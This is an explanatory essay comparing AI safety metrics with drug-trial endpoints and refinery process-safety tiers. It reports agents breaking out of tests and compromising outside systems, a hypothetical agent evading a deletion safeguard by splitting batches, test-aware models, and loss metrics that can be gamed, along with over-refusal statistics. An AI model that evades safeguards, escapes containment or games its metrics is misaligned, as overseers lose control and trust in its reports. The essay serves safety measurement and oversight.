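In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of OpenAI's models and argued for perplexity as a shared metric. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He prefers perplexity to benchmarks because it summarises broad ability in one number, does not saturate as they do, and is available before the riskier reinforcement learning begins.

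Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, widened the proposal, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. In structural terms, the model's capability is the load, people's ability to monitor and control it is the strength, and the agreed limit is the permitted weight. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

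### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but names three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, show the size of the omission:

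| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. That is a serious fault in a measure meant to keep models below a threshold. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) makes a similar observation from OpenAI's graph, on which pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Scores also depend on how text is split into units, so two companies' losses are hard to compare.

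A developer can also make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for example by changing the last steps of training, because customers never see the figure. But it would have to sell a worse product or lie to look worse on a capability index. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such a crude trick but might struggle with subtler ones.

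Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and heavy training can amplify a mistake in any one of them. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, four recent models score better as their pretraining gets stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, 机器之心 reports, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested. Stronger pretraining may also make models harder to monitor, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

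Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the figures. Anthropic says the existing legal thresholds also need replacing. California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer.

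Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on perplexity despite its gaps, as a starting point that others could amend. They worry more that companies would go on discovering better training methods without using them on their largest models. A company that left the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Because a margin that depends only on an agreement could disappear in a single training run, they would also limit research on training methods.

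## Give benefit and harm separate endpoints: drug trials

The third of the five decisions is how to count, which includes whether to combine useful work and harm in one score. People who test medicines decided long ago to score them separately.

A drug trial usually assigns patients at random to the drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Before the first patient joins, the researchers name an *endpoint*, the outcome they will use to judge whether the drug works, such as a stroke within two years. They choose it in advance because the more outcomes they test, the more likely it is that one will look like a success by chance. If a drug does nothing and the researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% standard, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like an effect.

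Researchers can't name the harms in advance in the same way, because the worst ones are often surprises. So doctors in the trial record every *adverse event*, meaning anything bad that happens to a patient, whether or not they suspect the drug. Comparing the groups can then reveal patterns that no single doctor would have seen. For example, if more patients break a leg in the drug group than in the control group, the drug may be making people dizzy.

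Different people judge benefit and harm. In a well-run trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, and a committee that also doesn't know decides whether a particular death counts as a stroke death. A separate safety board sees the results by group during the trial and can recommend stopping early.

Regulators also keep the results separate. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fill in a table with rows for the disease, the existing treatments, the benefit, and the risks and how to manage them. They record the evidence and their conclusion for each row, and don't combine the rows into a single score. A drug that causes serious infections in one patient in five might be worth approving for a fatal cancer but not for hay fever, so a fixed formula for combining benefit and harm would be wrong for one of them. The reviewers still have to weigh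 benefit against harm, since approval is a yes or a no. They do this last and explain it in words, so a doctor who disagrees can look at both results and decide differently for a particular patient.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Many people have extra, early heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave such patients drugs that suppress the early beats. The FDA had approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, for more serious rhythm problems, and their makers estimated that over 200,000 Americans were taking them. But nobody had shown that the drugs helped patients live longer. The early beats were a *surrogate endpoint*, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters.

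The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress early heartbeats, a surrogate endpoint. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 patients who had had a heart attack, had at least six early beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. The researchers first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's early beats, and found one for 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate endpoint in everyone who took them in the main trial. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

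Suppose the trial had merged benefit and harm by counting patients as successes if they were alive with a corrected heartbeat. If the drugs had kept suppressing early beats, 674 of the 730 patients on them (92%) would have qualified. Most of the placebo patients would have failed because nothing was suppressing their early beats. The merged score would therefore have favoured the drugs, even though they multiplied the death rate by 2.5.

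The usual list of side effects would also have missed the harm, which appeared only when deaths were compared with those in a placebo group. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, but no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, angina or non-fatal heart attacks. A later trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and review.

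In the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the Cleveland cardiologist Maloney (1989) concluded that doctors should not assume a drug works because it reduces premature heartbeats. He also credited the early warning to the trial's design, which kept the safety board and statisticians independent of both the investigators and the manufacturers.

In a smaller trial of another heart drug, lorcainide, the researchers had evidence of harm and set it aside. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a critique of trial methods, reports that they gave lorcainide to 48 patients and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide and one on placebo had died. Among the patients still available for a heart recording, 8% on lorcainide and 38% on placebo had severe rhythm problems. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective and that they had not designed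 the study to evaluate survival. They had measured the benefit only in patients who were still available for a recording, which excluded anyone the drug had killed.

### The distance between two doses

Pharmacologists use two doses to measure the gap between a dose that helps and a dose that harms, which a doctor can't learn from separate results for benefit and harm. The ED50 is the dose that is effective in half of patients, and the TD50 is the dose that is toxic to half of them.

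therapeutic index = TD50 ÷ ED50

A drug with an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg has a therapeutic index of 10. A more potent version with an ED50 of 1 mg and a TD50 of 10 mg has the same index, so greater potency alone doesn't raise the index.

The index has the same weakness as the safety factor of 1.5 for beams, because it compares midpoints and ignores how much people vary. A stricter ratio uses the tails. It divides the TD1, the dose toxic to 1% of patients, by the ED99, the dose effective in 99%. Suppose that the logarithms (base 10) of the doses people need, and of the doses that harm them, both follow bell curves. The 99th percentile of a bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so with a standard deviation of 0.2:

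ED99 = 10 × 10^(2.33 × 0.2) = 29 mg

TD1 = 100 ÷ 10^(2.33 × 0.2) = 34 mg

Doubling the standard deviation to 0.4 leaves the index at 10 and changes everything else:

| | Spread of 0.2 | Spread of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic index (TD50 ÷ ED50) | 10 | 10 |
| ED99 | 29 mg | 85 mg |
| TD1 | 34 mg | 12 mg |
| TD1 ÷ ED99 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| Patients harmed at the ED99 | 0.4% | 43% |

With the narrow spread, a doctor can prescribe about 30 mg to everyone. With the wide spread, no single dose suits everyone, because the dose that helps nearly everyone poisons 43% of them, and a dose low enough to poison only 1% helps just 57%.

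Either ratio also covers only the harm researchers chose to measure. Flecainide could have a favorable index for dizziness and still raise the death rate after a heart attack.

### When the benefit and the harm are one action

Some side effects have little to do with how a drug works, and chemists can sometimes remove them by changing the molecule. Warfarin's bleeding risk is harder to remove because it comes from the same action that prevents clots. The drug slows the liver's production of several proteins that blood needs in order to clot, so fewer clots form in the heart and travel to the brain, but a burst blood vessel bleeds for longer. A stronger warfarin would prevent clots and cause bleeding at lower doses, so the therapeutic index would stay about the same.

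Warfarin is the closest counterpart in medicine to an AI system whose safety and competence draw on the same abilities. Doctors haven't found a way to measure its safety separately from its main effect, so they measure that effect and keep it within limits. A blood test gives the patient's clotting time as a ratio in which 1 is normal, and the target for most patients is between 2 and 3. One person may need 2 mg a day to reach it and another 10 mg. A change of diet or an antibiotic can move either patient out of range, so testing continues throughout treatment.

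Trials of such drugs still report clots and bleeds separately. Preventing clots is likely to increase bleeding, but the size of the increase can vary between drugs. The ARISTOTLE trial compared warfarin with a newer drug, apixaban, in 18,201 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Strokes and similar clots occurred at a rate of 1.27% a year on apixaban and 1.60% on warfarin, and major bleeding at 2.13% on apixaban and 3.09% on warfarin. Apixaban did better on both measures, although it also works by preventing clots.

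Doctors manage flecainide's risks partly by choosing who gets it. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review, reports a good safety record in patients without structural heart disease when the drug's blood concentration stays between 0.2 and 1 μg/mL. Some doctors may now be too cautious, since *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that they have extended the CAST result to kinds of heart disease the trial never studied.

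AI developers have similar controls. A filter that blocks suspicious requests has a threshold, which works something like a dose. A stricter threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the overlap between the two kinds determines whether any threshold works well. A more accurate filter can reduce the overlap, but a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and then the developer has to know who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

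The threshold also needs adjusting after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. Unlike warfarin patients, who don't try to bleed, people who want a harmful answer will reword the question until they get past the filter.

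### What 3,000 patients can rule out

A harm can still happen even if a trial records no cases of it. If none of *n* patients experiences the harm, its rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it is the general form of the calculation that required 30,000 injected faults without a miss. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

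If nobody among 3,000 patients has liver failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, 1,000 of them might have liver failure. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports from doctors and manufacturers after approval, and researchers search health records for patterns.

Reports of this kind work best for unusual harms, such as liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old. The deaths in CAST did not look unusual, because people with heart disease often die of it. A doctor with 20 patients like those in the trial would have expected 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.5 with them, and could hardly have noticed the difference. It took a randomised trial, begun after the FDA had approved both drugs, to detect the harm.

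The rule applies to software tests, including tests of AI. XSTest, a common benchmark for chatbots, contains 200 unsafe requests. A model that handles all 200 properly could still fail on 1.5% of similar ones. To show that it deletes data less than once in 10,000 tasks, the maintenance agent from the first section would need to complete 30,000 tasks on the live database without a deletion. At 500 tasks a month, that would take five years. The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use, but attackers don't pick their requests at random.

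### Three results for one model

For a chatbot, the equivalent of an adverse event is *harmful compliance*, which means giving usable help with a harmful request. The opposite error is *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request. The benefit is the share of harmless requests that the chatbot answers well. Many safety tests have reported a single refusal rate, which does not distinguish a careful model from one that refuses indiscriminately.

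Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models whose weights anyone can download. Five of them, on a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous and truly harmful ones:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests met with unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
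| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused the most harmless requests, yet it produced more unsafe content than any other model except DeepSeek. Qwen did well on both measures, which shows that a model could avoid both errors. The correlation between the two errors across all 21 models was −0.03. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

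Such figures are more informative if the harmful and harmless requests are otherwise similar, for the same reason that a trial's placebo group should resemble its drug group. Otherwise a model can score well by reacting to alarming words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs requests that name the same event or institution, where one asks for an explanation and the other asks the model to argue for something harmful. It also puts alarming words in harmless settings, such as *morphine* in a chemistry course or *liquidate assets* in venture capital.

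Some researchers merge the two rates. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports both and then combines them in an F1 score, which balances the harmful requests a model refuses against the harmless ones it refuses by mistake. Suppose that two models each face 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. One lets through 50 of the harmful requests and refuses 25 of the harmless ones:

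2 × 450 ÷ (2 × 450 + 50 + 25) = 0.923

The other lets through 20 and refuses 60:

2 × 480 ÷ (2 × 480 + 20 + 60) = 0.923

A service for teenagers should probably use the second model, while a pharmacists' reference tool might do better with the first. Both buyers need the two rates. The F1 score would also change with the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the test.

Anthropic reports harmless responses and wrongful refusals separately in its September 2026 system card, the safety document it published with Claude Fable 5.1. It tested the model on harmful and harmless requests in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no added instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On Anthropic's own website, where the model also receives safety instructions, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of the harmful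 requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. The instructions cut harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47% but led the model to refuse about one in 300 harmless requests. Most customers would accept that tradeoff, which they can see because the two rates are reported separately.

The same tests contain a small version of the warfarin problem. When asked for the dose of an injected drug, the model refused and then explained how to inject more safely, which can prevent an infection but is also advice on injecting. Anthropic's graders deliberately err on the strict side, and they marked many such answers as harmful for their practical detail, even when the answers discouraged drug use.

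Judgements of harm are less reliable than judgements of refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI models as judges and found that the models agreed well about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. A developer who can afford only one panel of human judges should have it judge harm, without telling it which model wrote each answer.

### Answers that are neither help nor refusal

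A chatbot can also fail by neither refusing nor helping. *EmoRSS* (2026), which presents a method for reducing refusals of emotional but harmless requests, had people annotate two models' replies to 128 such requests. With the method, the number of real answers rose from 98 to 112 for one model and from 110 to 119 for the other. Some of the gain came from requests where the model had previously only sympathised with the user, a failure that would not be counted in a refusal rate. Harmful compliance stayed the same in the first model and rose from 0.52% to 2.08% in the second.

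For harmful requests, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) puts endlessly repetitive answers and unclassifiable answers in separate categories. It counts both in the total, so the rates of refusal and harmful compliance need not add up to 100%. Dropping these answers would repeat the mistake of the lorcainide trial, which compared only the patients who remained.

Refusals also make benefit harder to measure. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters blocked many science questions or passed them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when the weaker model answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. On the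 company's overall index, its score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Drug researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking their pills. They still analyse those patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, because they want to know what happens when a doctor prescribes the drug. Similarly, counting refusals as failures measures what a customer gets from the model alone.

### Safety scores need a capability baseline

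A model that can write only nonsense cannot help a criminal, so a safety score means little unless the model is known to work. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the scores can mislead. The researchers studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on examples of one task. They fine-tuned four small models, put 1,840 harmful requests to each version, and tested how well each version did the task.

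Models trained on tasks that called for one-letter or one-word answers began answering everything that way, including harmful requests. A second AI model, which judged whether each answer was safe, marked many of the single letters as unsafe. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one model's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, and its apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Much of the rise in harmful answers probably came from the judge misclassifying meaningless answers. Marking those answers as safe would have been correct, but the resulting perfect safety score would have been useless.

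Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of a model's answers alongside their safety, since high perplexity is a sign of incoherent text. They also recommend training each model until it does its job well before comparing safety. In their experiments, safety mostly got worse in the first rounds of training and recovered later. A researcher who stopped after one round would therefore report a safety problem that might not appear in a model a company had trained for accuracy. They tested only four small models, all in English, so the pattern may differ for larger models or other languages.

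The baseline also shows how a safety method affects accuracy. One such method, SafeLoRA, adjusts fine-tuning to protect a model's earlier safety training. For one model learning to answer science questions, the safest version of SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers from 3.6% to 3.3% but also reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 67.7%. For another learning school mathematics, a version chosen for accuracy reduced harmful answers from 8.5% to 6.9% and raised accuracy from 72.8% to 79.1%. Judged on harmful answers alone, SafeLoRA improved both models, but the first lost 6.4 percentage points of accuracy for a 0.3-point reduction in harmful answers.

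## Count warning events as well as accidents: process safety indicators

Drug trials count harms that have already happened to patients. Operators of dangerous plants also have to decide whether to count near misses, a decision the oil refining industry made after an explosion.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while starting it up. At one point the tower held 158 feet of flammable liquid while the control system showed the operators less than 8 feet. Pressure opened three relief valves, and the liquid poured into a disposal drum, erupted from the drum's open stack and ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All 15 died in or around contractors' trailers that BP had put near the unit, the closest 121 feet away, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* by the US Chemical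 Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents.

The year before, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". CSB found that this rate excluded deaths, and that the refinery had three in 2004. Leaks of material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's refining executives considered stepping in but did not, because the injury rate had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were acceptably safe.

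Slips and explosions have different causes. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one person at a time, and a company can prevent many of them with handrails, gloves and careful habits. Explosions and large leaks come from corroded pipes, excess pressure, broken instruments and bad procedures, which handrails and gloves don't fix. In 2004, BP's safety programme collected 48,000 observations of people at work but rarely examined the equipment.

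The refinery also made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery, so its financial performance didn't reveal the danger either. Regulators relied on the injury rate too. CBS News quoted the CSB's criticism that OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophes.

### Four tiers

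In 2007 CSB recommended that the refinery workers' union and the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), write a standard for measuring process safety. API published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. The standard combines *lagging indicators*, which count harmful events, with *leading indicators*, which measure the state of the safeguards before harm occurs. The examples below come from a companion guide, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS).

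| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A fire that does at least $100,000 of damage |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire that does between $2,500 and $100,000 of damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens because the pressure is too high |
| 4 | The upkeep of the safeguards | The share of equipment inspections done on time |

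The fourth edition, published in August (API, 2026), adjusts the dollar thresholds for inflation. Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly and use Tiers 3 and 4 internally, because the lower tiers depend on the equipment at each site.

The definitions exclude ordinary slips and falls. If a worker falls off a ladder in a process unit and misses a week of work, the fall counts as a process safety event only if a chemical release caused it.

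To compare sites of different sizes, companies calculate a rate:

rate = events ÷ hours worked × 200,000

One hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year. A refinery with one Tier 1 event in 3 million hours has a rate of 0.067 per 200,000 hours. The hours include those worked by contractors, who may make up as much as half of the workforce.

Hours worked are a doubtful measure of exposure to explosions. If the refinery cut its staff by a third and still had one event, its rate would rise to 0.1. A long overhaul that brought in hundreds of contractors would lower the rate. The amount of flammable material in the equipment would be the same in each case.

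The rate also treats every Tier 1 event alike, so the industry calculates a second rate from severity points. An event can score 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, such as injuries, fire damage and the size of the release. A fire that kills one worker (9 points) and does $2 million of damage (3 points) scores 12, while a release just over the threshold that hurts nobody scores 1.

### 77 events at 92 refineries

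In 2025, 92 US refineries with about 94% of the country's capacity reported 77 Tier 1 events, API found.

| Year | Refineries reporting | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | 359 | 0.2681 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.0952 | 290 | 0.1878 |
| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.0612 | 182 | 0.1311 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 182 | 0.1356 |

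API warns against comparing one year with the next and prefers a five-year average. The first full five-year average of the Tier 1 rate, for 2015, was 0.0882. The latest is 0.0655, which is 26% lower. Nearly all of that fall came before 2021, and the rate has been roughly flat since, even though a 2021 revision moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The fall since 2012 is larger, at 33%, but the 2012 figure averages only two years, one of them the unusually bad 2011.

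API's warning is sound. With 77 events, random variation alone gives the 2025 rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.045 to 0.072. The rates for 2022, 2023 and 2024 all fall within that range, so we can't tell from these figures whether refineries were safer in 2025 than in the previous three years.

The uncertainty is far greater for a single site. The average refinery had 77 ÷ 92, or 0.84, Tier 1 events in the year. If events happen independently, the chance of a year with none is

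e^(−0.84) ≈ 43%

and for a refinery twice as dangerous as the average it is

e^(−1.67) ≈ 19%

The more dangerous site would therefore record no events in about one year in five. Over a single year, it would record more events than the average site only 57% of the time. It would tie 24% of the time and look safer 19% of the time.

CSB made this objection in 2012. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* lists nine shortcomings, the first being that most sites, and possibly most companies, have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events for the counts to be useful. The second is that companies define the more frequent Tier 3 and Tier 4 events in their own ways, so nobody can compare them across sites. CSB also complained that the standard left out leaks that control systems had kept small and gave too little protection to employees who report near misses. The committee that wrote the standard included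 no statisticians, and the union had walked out in 2009 because industry representatives outnumbered everyone else. CSB nevertheless closed its recommendation as acceptably met in 2022. The *Recommendation Status Change Summary* from that year repeats the complaint about the committee's membership but does not mention the low event counts.

### The injury rate is mostly chance

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which misled BP, has the same statistical problem. For every 200,000 hours worked, it counts the work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined it in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, using about 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies.

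In one invented example, a company has a single injury in 200,000 hours of work. Its injury rate is 1.0 per 200,000 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. In another, a medium-sized company has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) and a large one has 24 in 6 million hours (0.8). Even if the two were equally safe, the medium-sized company would look at least this much worse about 13% of the time.

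In the real data, Hallowell and colleagues attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate to chance, and needed at least 100 months of a company's history to predict its later rate reasonably well. A buyer who picks the contractor with the lower rate is therefore mostly rewarding luck. The researchers also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because deaths are rare and a noisy measure would have trouble predicting them even if the two were related. The finding is still consistent with the Baker panel's view that a company should not use one as a stand-in for the other.

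### Do the warnings predict accidents?

CCPS describes Tier 2 events as a leading indicator for Tier 1, but API's annual national totals show no sign that Tier 2 events predict Tier 1 events a year ahead. The two rates moved in the same direction in 9 of 14 year-to-year changes, but when the Tier 2 rate rose or fell, the Tier 1 rate moved the same way the following year only 4 times out of 13. This rough test is hard to pass, because an unusually bad year tends to precede a more ordinary one, and national totals hide what happens at each site.

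Several published studies report that leading indicators do predict safety, including a 2016 study of oil and gas by Salas and Hallowell. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they used the injury rate as the outcome in that earlier work. A noisy outcome is more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one, so the studies may well be right about injuries. But they provide little evidence about explosions if injuries and explosions have different causes.

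The record at Texas City is more encouraging for the use of warning indicators. By August 2004, the refinery accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year, and 45% over five years. Ranking BP's refineries by these losses would have put Texas City at the top seven months before the explosion. The most direct warning was that, in the five years before the accident, workers had filled the tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. In nearly half, the liquid level stayed above that range for over an hour.

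However, the CSB collected these facts because the refinery had exploded. To judge how well such warnings predict explosions, an investigator would also need to know how many refineries overfilled their towers for years without one, and that figure isn't available. A warning that precedes every accident but also occurs at most safe sites would be little help in choosing where to send inspectors.

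The best argument for the lower tiers comes from engineering. Engineers know that a blocked relief valve is dangerous because it can't release pressure, and they don't need a correlation with accidents to show this. The argument is strongest where the safeguard's job is well understood, as with a valve or an alarm, and weaker for general measures such as safety culture survey scores.

### Counts that depend on who reports

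Tier 3 counts usually depend on people reporting events, and people have reasons not to. The Texas City disposal drum had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were missing from every BP database, and only two led to a safety investigation. The refinery's business plan for 2005 listed incomplete reporting "in fear of consequences" as a key risk.

A rising count of near misses may be good news, because workers may be reporting a larger share of them. If a plant has 200 near misses in a year and workers report 20% of them, the count is 40. If it has 150 the next year and workers report 40%, the count is 60. The plant has become safer, but its indicator has risen by half. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) says that companies with new reporting programmes often see such a rise at first.

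Bonuses can make the problem worse. In 2003 and 2004, half of the Texas City bonus depended on cost and a tenth on safety, measured only by the injury rate. In 2003, BP dropped the share of process safety tasks that staff completed from the bonus formula. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager in charge blamed the change to the bonus. Restoring the measure might have raised the figure without making the refinery safer, because workers also ticked off steps they had not done, which is a general problem with targets.

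Official figures can omit even deaths. ISHN's *Murky stats mask deaths at U.S. refineries* (2005) reported that US labour statistics showed no refinery deaths in 2002 or 2003, although a newspaper found at least nine.

Fear and bonuses distort automatic counts less than counts that depend on people reporting events. At Texas City, a computer recorded every high liquid level in the tower. Managers could have counted these events without asking anyone to admit a mistake, but they never looked at the record.

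### The agent's four tiers

The company with the maintenance agent could sort its own events in the same way.

| Tier | What it covers | Example | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm done | The agent deletes orders that nobody can restore | Tasks on the live database |
| 2 | Harm stopped late | The agent deletes a table, and a colleague restores it within the hour | Tasks on the live database |
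| 3 | Safeguard challenged | The database refuses a deletion of more than 1,000 rows | Commands the agent issues |
| 4 | Safeguard overdue for checking | Nobody has tested this month whether the backups restore | Checks due |

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose rates of this kind, such as unauthorised tool uses per 1,000 tool calls. For companies where people review an AI system's work, they suggest planting errors and recording the share that the reviewers catch, which is a Tier 4 measure and a form of fault injection. The paper contains no data on whether the rates predict harm.

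The lower tiers would provide useful data sooner than accident counts. In the first section's example, the agent deletes data on 1 task in 10,000 and handles 500 tasks a month on the live database, or 6,000 a year. The company should therefore expect 0.6 deletions a year, which gives it a 55% chance of a year with none. If the agent deleted data twice as often, that chance would still be 30%. But if the database refuses a command on 1 task in 100, there will be about 60 refusals a year, and an increase to 120 would be far too large to attribute to chance.

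The company also has an advantage over a refinery, because software can log every refusal. It should keep the log where the agent can't edit it. Someone still has to read a sample of the entries, since some refusals will block legitimate instructions to delete a lot of data.

As in the scripted tests, a capable agent can get around the limit by deleting in smaller batches. The refusals then stop while the danger to the database grows. A fall in Tier 3 events could therefore mean that the agent is behaving better or that it is getting better at avoiding the safeguard. The company can check which by adding up all the rows the agent deletes in a day.

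Better performance can distort the rate in another way. An agent that triggers one refusal in every 100 tasks and uses 50 commands per task has a rate of 0.2 refusals per 1,000 commands. A more efficient agent that finishes the same tasks with as many refusals but only 20 commands per task has a rate of 0.5. It looks more than twice as dangerous because it uses fewer commands. Counting refusals per task avoids this, but makes an agent with long tasks look worse than one with short tasks.

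### What AI developers report now

AI developers have no equivalent of Recommended Practice 754. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this the next day, but it had not disclosed an earlier case, in which its agents took over a German wiki, in the same way. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and the wiki case as another instance of misalignment, like others it had already described. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI also said neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

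Some governments require AI developers to report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must do so within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious incidents (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki case but would not say when. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also gives large developers 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours.

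These duties mostly resemble Tier 1. California defines a critical safety incident largely by death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A command that a safeguard blocked would seldom qualify. Refineries also publish their Tier 2 events, so outsiders could see 259 events in 2025 instead of 77.

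Investigators also need good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep logs of what an agent did, along with details of the system and the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. It also sets out what a report should contain.

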